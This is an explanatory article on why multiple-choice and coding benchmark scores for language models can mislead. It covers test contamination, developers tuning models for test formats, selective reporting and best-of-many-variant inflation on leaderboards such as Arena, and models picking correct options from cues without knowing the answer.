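*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, from March 2026, reports that rewording exam questions lowered accuracy by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, 5.1 in mathematics and 2.1 in history. These drops only loosely match the leaks that the study found online, although it reports a match. Law is one of the professional subjects, where 12.7% of the questions had leaked, slightly below the overall rate of 13.8%. The rates for single subjects are based on only nine questions each. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, rewording lowered GPT-4o's score by only about 2 points, so a loss of 20 points may mean that the new wording also made the questions harder.

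*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested two recent Chinese models on 89 coding tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and on modified versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper interprets the drops as a sign of overfitting to familiar tasks. But the two drops are similar, as they would also be if the modified tasks were harder, and the paper has no comparison with a model that could not have seen the original tasks.

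The same paper has much stronger evidence of leaks in base models, which have only been pretrained. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, often in their original order. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced its full text, options and correct answer. By this measure, 85.4% of OpenBookQA had leaked, along with 80.1% of GSM8K, 34.6% of GPQA and 6.9% of MMLU. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced nothing from OpenBookQA or GPQA and less than 0.1% of MMLU. Unlike filling in a hidden option, reciting whole questions that are not in the prompt is very hard to explain by good guessing.

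The effect on the scores is less clear. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counts every leaked question as wrong, which lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moves it from first to last among four models. This overcorrects, because a model might have answered a memorized question correctly anyway. The published figures imply that, on the questions not counted as leaked, ERNIE scored about 97% on OpenBookQA, compared with 98.6% overall, and about 86% on GSM8K, compared with 91.2% overall. ERNIE may have memorized these questions too, even though it did not recite them, so only a retest on new questions would settle how good the model is.

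### Private and refreshed tests

A new test stays new only if its questions stay out of training data. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, keeps its test questions private, publishes scores on a leaderboard and releases only sample questions that are not in the test.

Outsiders cannot check secret questions for errors. One question in the public half of MMLU-CF asks for the advantages of electron beam welding and offers "Absence of porosity", "Welds are clean", "Distortion less" and "All of these". The answer key marks "Welds are clean" rather than "All of these", so a model that knows the subject would probably lose the point. The secret half may contain similar errors, but only its owners can look for them.

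Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Zhao and colleagues left out the options when GPT-4o rated the difficulty, so as not to give them away, but their quality check sent questions and options to three companies' models. Zhang and colleagues also had to send GSM1k to the providers. They believed that providers typically don't train on such queries, but kept some finished problems in reserve in case they were wrong. Replacing the full set would be expensive, since they had paid about $180,000 to the people who wrote and checked it. (Models with public weights avoid the problem, because testers can run them on their own computers.)

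Splitting a test at random into a public and a private half gives an easy way to detect contamination. Before the public half of MMLU-CF was released, almost every model's scores on the two halves were within a point of each other. If a later model does much better on the public half, the gap cannot be because the private half is harder. This method would miss contamination if training on the public questions raised scores on both halves equally.

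Other benchmarks replace their questions regularly. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates this for a test of questions about images. Each update takes one to two hours and costs about $30, and 96% of the answers were correct in a manual check. But the new version did not measure quite the same thing as the old one. The rank correlation between versions was 0.83 for the average scores of six models and only 0.43 for scores on individual tasks. Testers must also rerun older models whenever the questions change, because otherwise a rise in scores may only mean that the new questions are easier.

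Makers of public tests can add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that marks a file as test material. Developers can then search for the string and remove any document that contains it. This takes almost no effort, but it depends on developers' cooperation and fails when someone copies a question without the string, as a blog post quoting one GPQA problem usually would.

### OpenAI and SWE-bench Verified

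SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from bug reports in public software projects. OpenAI created it in 2024 by selecting the better tasks from an older benchmark, and developers widely used it to compare models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presents evidence of contamination in the company's own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 questioned each model about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks that they were very unlikely to have guessed. Given only a task's ID, Gemini wrote out the corrected code and the line numbers of the change. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

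This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions, but not how much this raised their scores. In one case, the tests required a feature that the task description never mentioned, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes, which an experienced programmer might also know.

OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because some of its tasks were flawed. It examined 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. Those flawed tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything except those would score about 84%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%.

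OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later audited that test in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and noted that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

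## How can developers raise a score without training on its questions?

A developer can remove every copy of a test from its training data and still publish a score that overstates the model's ability. For example, it can train the model on similar questions. It can also run the test in several ways, or on several versions of the model, and publish only the best result.

### What counts as gaming

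Gaming a benchmark means raising the score without equally improving the ability it is supposed to measure. Most preparation improves the ability but also raises the score in other ways. Suppose a medical student works through ten years of past exam papers and her mark rises by 12 points. Part of the gain comes from medicine she learned, which would also help her in an oral exam or with a patient. The rest comes from knowing how the examiners phrase questions and which topics they favor. If the medicine accounts for 8 points, the other 4 come from gaming, even though she didn't cheat.

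Contamination means that test questions are in the training data, which can happen without anyone trying to raise the score. A developer who adds them on purpose is gaming the benchmark through contamination, but most of the methods in this section need no leaked questions. Legitimate improvement raises ability along with the score. For example, a model trained on more pharmacology textbooks should do better on MedQA and also answer more questions about drugs correctly. To tell gaming from legitimate improvement, a tester can check whether the gain remains when the same knowledge is tested in another form.

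Some ways of raising a score are hard to classify as gaming. A model may know the answer to a four-option medical question but respond by writing four more questions. Teaching it to reply with one letter raises its score without adding medical knowledge, but the new score is a better measure of what it knows. The score can be misleading when people compare it with that of a model that has not had the same training.

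### Training on the test task

Developers can raise a score by training on material that resembles a benchmark's format and content, without using its actual questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports in late 2023. Some added question-and-answer data to pretraining, and Google and Meta chose the mixture of training text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

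The researchers tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and compared those trained before and after November 2023. Newer models often use more computing power, so the comparison had to allow for that. They estimated each model's training compute C as 6 × parameters × training tokens and fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c marks the amount of compute at which models begin to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

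Then they gave every model the same extra training. For the multiple-choice tests, each model made three passes through about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, each model trained on about 600,000 math problems.

| Test | Newer models' lead at equal compute | Size of the gap after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
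| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The remaining gap was statistically significant only on MMLU-Pro. Most of the practice questions had four options, so they prepared the models poorly for MMLU-Pro's ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options per question, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant.

Older models gained far more from the preparation than newer ones, as would be expected if the newer ones had already received it. To check this explanation, the researchers fine-tuned copies of older models and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead over the older ones. After the copies and the originals both received the full preparation, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

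The comparison holds compute fixed, so these results do not mean that models stopped improving. After the preparation, models with more compute still scored higher, and compute predicted MMLU scores almost perfectly. The preparation did change the order of models with similar compute. On average, a model moved 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking of 56 models, and one moved 16.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose that testers give every model the same practice before comparing them. They do not want to ban such practice, which they compare to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 meters above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage there, but the organizers didn't forbid altitude training afterward, and it became a normal way to prepare.

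### Is teaching the task the same as teaching the skill?

A developer could object that training on math problems makes a model better at math, which is what GSM8K measures. Fine-tuning older and newer models on the same 600,000 practice problems closed the gap between them, but that result alone doesn't rule out the objection. The gap could also have closed because the newer models had learned real arithmetic in pretraining and the older models then learned it from the practice problems.

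The evidence on MMLU is clearer because the researchers also asked its questions without the lettered list, comparing the probabilities of the options' full texts (the second scoring rule in the first section). The newer models' lead shrank from about 7 points to under 1, without any fine-tuning. Knowing more history or law should have helped them under both rules, and so should leaked answers. The newer models were apparently better mainly at handling lettered options, which doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot an ordinary question.

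Training for a test can also make a model worse at other tasks. Researchers at Apple investigated this in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They ranked web pages by similarity to practice questions from chosen benchmarks, kept the top 10% of the text, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on it. One model's pages resembled ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and another's resembled 39 different benchmarks. For comparison, a third model used pages selected by the DCLM classifier.

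| Pages selected for similarity to | Average on the ten standard benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| the ten standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| example instructions and simple explanations (DCLM) | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The model aimed at the ten benchmarks did best on those ten but lost about 2 points on the rest. Aiming at the 39 did not hurt the model on the ten, where it scored about as well as the DCLM model. In smaller runs, aiming at one to five benchmarks did not consistently raise scores on other tests, but adding more did. So the developer's objection is partly right. Training for many different tasks seems to teach something general, much more than training for a few does. With HellaSwag as the only target, a model trained on pages resembling it scored 61.5% on HellaSwag but 28.7% on MMLU, close to guessing.

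The 2-point loss is less certain than it looks. The model in the second row was tuned to the 39 benchmarks, so the fair comparison is with the DCLM model. But the DCLM team developed its classifier by checking candidates against benchmarks, and the 39 come from that team's own collection, so the DCLM model's score of 46.3 may also benefit from some tuning.

The same question applies to reasoning models. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) studied math models that other groups had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. According to those groups' own papers, the models beat the original by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then gave these models and the original the same short course of reinforcement learning. Each model trained first on a single solved problem, then on the benchmark's questions without seeing the answers. In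 this second stage, it was rewarded for giving its own most common answer.

The average gap almost disappeared. Although the models practised on test questions, contamination does not seem to explain the result, because in a separate check they did about equally well on a half of the test that they had not practised on. The course supplied only one correct answer, so it probably drew out an ability that the original model already had. Models that had trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, still kept a consistent lead.

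Comparing models after equal preparation is right for an engineer who will fine-tune a model anyway. It's less useful to someone who uses a chatbot as it comes, because they can't use an ability that appears only after more training. For that person, training by the developer makes the product better, provided it covered the kind of thing they ask.

### Choosing how to run the test

A developer can raise a model's reported score without any training through selective reporting, which means publishing the results that favor the model and leaving out the others. Many choices about what to report are defensible individually, but they mislead when the developer makes them after seeing the scores or makes them differently for its own model than for its rivals' models.

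The prompt format alone can decide a comparison. Evaluators usually scored ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by comparing the full texts of the options. With this method, the newer models in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had no real lead over the older ones. When the researchers listed the same options with letters, the newer models led by 12 points. The same change produced an 11-point lead on HellaSwag. The researchers published the results from both formats, but a company promoting a new model could have chosen only the results with lettered options and described them accurately. Changing the wording of the prompt can also move an MMLU score by 4 to 5 points, which is enough to put either of two equal models ahead.

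Developers can also choose the number of worked examples in the prompt. The first Hugging Face leaderboard for open models fixed it at 5 for MMLU, 10 for HellaSwag and 25 for ARC, so that every model had the same help. A company may use different numbers for the scores in its own table.

Developers also decide how many attempts a model gets. In 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, the paper on Google's Minerva models, described two ways of scoring MMLU. In one, the model saw five worked examples and the tester took its highest-scoring option. In the other, the model reasoned its way to an answer 16 times, and the most common answer counted. If a model answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts and always makes the same mistake in the others, the majority of five attempts will be right 68% of the time. If it is correct in 40% of attempts, the majority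 will be right 32% of the time. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on the rest, so it tends to raise the score of a model that is already fairly good.

Developers can also raise a score by choosing how much reasoning the model does. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra gives each model's best result across all levels of reasoning effort. This treats the models alike, but a customer who pays for less reasoning may get less accurate answers.

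Finally, developers choose which test results to publish. Suppose two equally good models take 20 tests and chance decides which one leads on each. Each will lead on about ten, so either company could publish only those tests and lead on all of them. Companies also drop tests that have become too easy, so a missing test does not prove that a company is hiding a poor result. Readers cannot tell which reason applies unless someone else has run the full set.

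Developers can also make a gain look larger by comparing their model with a weak baseline. The 27-point average gain that Wang and Heckel examined was measured against a model that nobody had prepared for the task.

### Picking the best of many variants

A developer usually has several candidate versions of a model before a release. If it tests them all and publishes the best score, that score will be too high on average, even when every version is equally good, because the highest score is partly due to luck.

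The size of the effect depends on the standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the model's true accuracy by chance. For accuracy p on a test of n questions, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

On a test of 198 questions, such as GPQA Diamond, a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or about 2.8 points. If chance errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. A developer who tests ten equally good versions and publishes only the best score can therefore expect to report about 84.4%, which is 4.4 points above their true accuracy.

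| Versions tested | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.4 |
| 27 | 5.7 |

Real versions of one model take the same 198 questions and tend to fail on the same ones, so their scores are not independent. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the excess in the best score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, picking the best of ten versions would add 2.2 points. The excess is also smaller on longer tests. With 14,042 questions, about the size of MMLU, the best of ten independent scores is about half a point too high.

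Luck affects high scores less. If ten versions of a model each had a true accuracy of 96%, the standard error on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would be 1.4 points, and the best of the ten scores would be about 2 points too high. That is still more than half of the 3.4-point range in OpenAI's table for the benchmark. Nobody outside the companies knows how many versions each of them tested.

If some versions really are better, picking the top scorer is also a sensible way to find a good one. Suppose the true accuracies of the versions vary with a standard deviation τ, and the standard error is σ. On average, the share of the winner's lead over the other versions that is real is

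τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If τ and σ are equal, half of the lead will disappear on new questions. Developers can avoid this inflation by choosing the version on one set of questions and publishing its score on another.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best public evidence on this kind of testing comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which is not a multiple-choice test. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that it beats model j with probability

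πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ).

On the usual rating scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed records of 2 million of these contests. They found that some companies had tested unreleased models under false names and did not have to publish the results. Meta had 27 such models on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google had 10 in the first months of that year. The researchers could not see the private scores, so they could not show directly that Meta published its highest-scoring one. The paper discloses that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

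In an experiment on repeated testing, two identical copies of one of Cohere's models received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena rejected much of this in a published reply. It pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so their scores are consistent with each other. That's true, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the best of many scores benefits from this random variation. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error was about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would initially score roughly 20 points too high.

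Arena estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each inflates a rating by about 11 points. Its better argument is that this excess fades as new visitors vote, since another 3,000 votes would roughly halve it. But newspapers and customers give a model the most attention in its first days. Arena added that any developer may test several variants, and that this helps them find their best model.

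Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on varying amounts of Arena data. Without any, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 requests from Arena users. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture, it won 49.9%. Its MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the gain was specific to the kind of request in the data. Arena objected that a language model, not people, judges ArenaHard, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement human voters would have noticed.

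A developer can also raise a score by entering a different version of a model from the one it releases. Meta's Llama 4 announcement, quoted in Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the model Maverick, which was not the version people could download. After complaints, LMArena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had entered a "customized model to optimize for human preference." They released more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons (The Decoder, 2025).

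When the operators tested the public version, it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews. Meta replied that it experiments with many variants, and an executive denied manipulating the scores. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not forbid customized versions and that Meta had labeled its entry experimental. Visitors did prefer the tuned version's answers, though it is debatable whether that made it a better chatbot, and people who downloaded Maverick got a different version from the one that earned the advertised rating.

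Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, in force since April 2026, requires a company that wants a launch rating for an unreleased model to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Ratings from anonymous tests remain preliminary until enough new votes come in. Companies may still test several variants and withdraw them, with no fixed limit on the number.

Outsiders could at least count the variants on Arena because the contests took place on a public site. If a multiple-choice test's questions and answers are published, a company can score a hundred versions of a model on its own computers without outsiders knowing.

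### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Under Goodhart's law, a benchmark score should lose some of its value as evidence when developers compete to raise it. MMLU accuracy was a better way to compare models' knowledge before some developers began training for lettered questions. The competition may still be useful. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks but argues that they have been the main driver of progress in machine learning. Companies competed for nearly a decade on ImageNet, one of the image recognition benchmarks whose rankings mostly carried over to other images. The rules of statistics required researchers to lock the test away, but they put it on the internet. Hardt calls benchmarks "the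 mistake that made machine learning." He admits that people noticed their success in hindsight and cannot yet fully explain it.

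## How can a model pick the right option without knowing the answer?

A model can choose the right option without knowing the answer, even when the question is new to it and nobody has prepared it for the test. It can use the options themselves to rule some out, detect that one differs from the rest, or infer what the question must have been. Models also tend to favor certain option letters, which can raise or lower a score.

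### Recognizing an answer and producing one

A model taking a multiple-choice test only has to separate the correct option from a few wrong ones, whereas a model writing its own answer has to find a correct one among all the texts it could write. Chandak and colleagues illustrate the difference with an MMLU-Pro question about the total change in entropy, a physical measure of disorder, when 14 grams of nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Nine of the ten options are amounts in joules per kelvin, such as 2.3 J/K or −4.8 J/K, and the correct option is "0", with no unit.

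The entropy of the gas rises by

n × R × ln 2 = 0.5 × 8.314 × 0.693 = 2.88 J/K,

where n is the amount of gas in moles and R is the gas constant. In a reversible expansion the surroundings lose exactly as much entropy, so the total change is zero. A test-taker who forgets the surroundings can still get the point in two ways. The "0" stands out because it has no unit. And 2.88 is not on the list, which suggests that the calculation has missed something. Neither clue is available to someone who asks the same question without options.

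Gemma 3 27B missed both clues. It answered 2.89 J/K when it had no options to choose from. When given the options, it calculated 2.88 J/K and chose the closest one, 3.2.

Length can also give an answer away. Another MMLU-Pro question asks which cell components bacteria lack. The correct option lists six components, and each of the nine wrong ones lists three.

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote multiple-choice questions as true-or-false statements, fill-in-the-blank sentences, and open-ended questions. The small model GLM4-9B got only 12% of the items right in every one of the four formats. Fine-tuning it on all four formats raised that share to 20%, while fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions alone mostly improved multiple-choice accuracy.

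### Tests with the question hidden

Hiding the question is a simple way to measure how much the options reveal. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models only the lettered options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of 12 cases, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct. Llama 2 70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%.

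Memorization did not seem to explain this. The researchers also showed the models each question with four blank options, or with the correct answer written next to all four letters, so that only a model that remembered the letter could do well. Scores stayed close to the baseline. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when they had to judge each option separately, which suggests they were using patterns across the set of options.

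Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on held-out questions. The last column below applies the correction for guessing from the first section, which makes tests with different numbers of options easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question | Corrected for guessing |
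|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, revised version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Two of these tests are repaired versions of older ones. In the original TruthfulQA, picking the odd option out often gave the right answer, so its makers cut each question to one right and one wrong option. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, selected partly to make the questions harder to answer from the options alone. It is hard to answer this way for models with no special training, but the trained model did even better on it than on HellaSwag.

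These scores measure how much the correct options differ from the wrong ones, not how an ordinary model behaves. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when given only the options. But a developer who fine-tunes a model on thousands of similar questions might unintentionally teach it some of the same patterns.

### Distractors written by a model

Without seeing the question, the trained model did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro's extra options should make guessing harder. Chandak and colleagues think the cause is that GPT-4-Turbo wrote the extra wrong options. If people write the correct answers and a model writes the wrong ones, the two can differ in style, and a classifier can learn the difference. HellaSwag also combines human-written answers with model-written wrong ones, and its options revealed the most about the correct answer in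 the 2024 experiments.

MMLU and MMLU-Pro also differ in their questions, which confounds the comparison between them. Mixed authorship can't be the only cause, because the trained model scored 61% without the questions on an imitation of MMLU produced by YourBench, a tool that has a language model write the question and all the options.

Models that write whole questions also tend to put the correct answer in certain positions. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Llama models favor A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favor B, and nearly all models use D too rarely. Shuffling the options fixes this, but it doesn't help when the wording gives the answer away.

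Rewriting the distractors can also create a new flaw. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, rewrote them in exam questions for Ukrainian judges, and accuracy without the question fell to 16.8%, well below chance. A test-taker could therefore raise their score by avoiding the options that look most plausible.

### Do models use shortcuts when they can see the question?

A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it is given one. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that share two options but have different correct answers. For example, both questions might offer "the sun" and "the rain", with the sun correct in one and the rain in the other. A model that uses only the options gives the same answer twice, so it gets exactly one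 right.

They assembled 820 such questions from six tests of everyday reasoning and compared 12 models. A model that owed its rank to shortcuts should have dropped in the ranking on the paired questions, but the order hardly changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. These values mean that only three or four of the 66 possible pairs of models changed order.

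This is good evidence that shortcuts did not decide the ranking. It is weaker evidence about the scores, because the ranking would also stay the same if all the models relied on shortcuts to a similar degree. The models, which included Llama 2 and Falcon, are old.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, examined 12 newer models. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the ARC questions correctly when it saw only the options. Reasoning before answering improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and test when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they did not.

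The researchers then read 180 explanations that three models wrote for their choices without seeing the ARC questions. Sometimes the models relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed what the question was. When a model guessed the question and chose correctly, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. Earlier exposure to the questions could have helped, though no guess matched the original word for word. A model's written reasoning also does not always show how it reached its answer.

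One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, a reaction that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle, which was wrong. Guidelines for human exams already advise writers to make all the options similar in content.

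Shortcuts may matter more on hard questions. When they answered without reasoning on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Cohere's Command R scored almost as well seeing only the answer options as they did seeing the questions too. Reasoning clearly widened the gap between the two scores, so a test that lets models reason is a better measure of whether they can answer the questions.

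### Filtering out the easy guesses

A test maker could remove every question that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov tried this on 11,990 four-option questions from the judges' exam. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options for each question, in eight random orders, and chose correctly 38.3% of the time. It was right all eight times on 1,419 questions. Random guessing would achieve that on about 0.2 questions on average.

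Removing the questions that Haiku usually got right left 8,128. Without seeing the questions, Haiku scored 20.4% on this set, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also stayed clearly above chance, while most of the other models were close to it. After a test is filtered with one model, a stronger model can still answer some questions without seeing them.

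Much of this success may reflect real legal knowledge. One question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to carry out "minor everyday transactions", a term from Ukraine's civil code, and one distractor changes "minor" to "various". Anyone who knows the code can spot the real phrase without the question, which shows knowledge of the law but not the ability to apply it to a problem. When given the questions, GPT-5.6 answered about 96% correctly.

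The exam had been public since 2024, so Ovcharov also checked for memorization. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 could sometimes restore a hidden distractor almost word for word, but they did no better on those items than on others when answering without the question. On LEXam, another law benchmark, the models scored at chance without the question. Its options are phrases such as "i and iii", which are meaningless without the statements they refer to in the question.

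### Why the letter and the order matter

Moving the correct option from B to D should not change a model's answer, but it sometimes does. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, describe the probability that a model gives to a letter as proportional to

(preference for the letter) × (belief in the option next to it).

In the counting question from the first section, 75 is option A and the correct answer, 76, is option B. A model might give 76 a probability of 0.4 and 75 a probability of 0.3, but be biased toward the letter A, with a weight of 0.4 against 0.2 for each of the other letters. Option A then gets 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and option B gets 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the model answers A. It would answer correctly if the two options traded places. With a probability of 0.8 for 76, it would answer correctly in either order.

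A model that favors option A could be favoring the letter or the first position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the letters, so that B, for example, could label the first option. GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias barely changed, but most of it disappeared when they removed the letters. So the letters were the main cause in that model, though some other models also favored certain positions.

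They then moved the correct answer to the same letter in every MMLU question. LLaMA 30B scored 68.2% when the answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's scores for its best and worst letters, with no worked examples in the prompt. The first four rows come from Zheng and colleagues.

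| Model | Answering at once | After step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 30.8 | not tested |
| LLaMA 30B | 27.0 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.3 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.1 | not tested |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

An ordinary MMLU score varies much less than this because the correct answers are spread over all four letters, so a preference for A helps on some questions and hurts on others. LLaMA 30B averaged 53.4% over the four versions, almost the same as its normal score of 53.1%.

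Small changes to how a test is presented or scored can still reorder models with similar scores. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on MMLU and found that such changes could move a model by as many as eight places. The changes included fixing the correct answer to one letter, replacing the letters with rare symbols and scoring the options differently. Shuffling the options in three subjects changed the rank of five models, and Yi-6B fell from third to ninth. But those three subjects together have only about 300 questions, and most of the models scored between 28% and 42%, so chance could explain some of the movement.

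By 2026 the problem was small for strong models working in English, especially when they reasoned before answering, but it was often larger in other languages. Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V4's was below 4 points in all four of the other languages that Li, Li and colleagues tested. DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost unaffected when it used its extended reasoning mode.

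Answers to individual questions can also change while the average stays stable. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) measured how often a model chose "unknown" on a test of social bias. Using one fixed order of options instead of all three changed the overall rate by only 0.21 points, but 7.8% of the items switched between "unknown" and a definite answer depending on the order. According to the same paper, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured very large effects of reordering in early models and traced them to cases where a model was unsure between its top choices.

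Ovcharov's results fit that explanation. With the question hidden, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2% of the time when the correct option was A and 65.0% of the time when it was D. Strong models may show little bias on MMLU mainly because they are rarely unsure of the answers. If so, the bias would reappear on harder tests.

Ovcharov also used these scores to separate the effect of letter preferences from the effect of information in the options. If a model ignores what the options say and picks each letter at a fixed rate, its accuracy when the correct answer is at A equals the rate at which it picks A, and the same holds for B, C and D. The four accuracies must then add up to 100%. Sonnet's added up to 143% and GPT-5.6's to 201%, so both were using the content of the options.

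### Replacing the right answer with "none of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models still do well when they cannot recognize a familiar answer. They replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of the questions. Six models, instructed to reason step by step, answered both versions of these 68.

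| Model | Original questions | Modified questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

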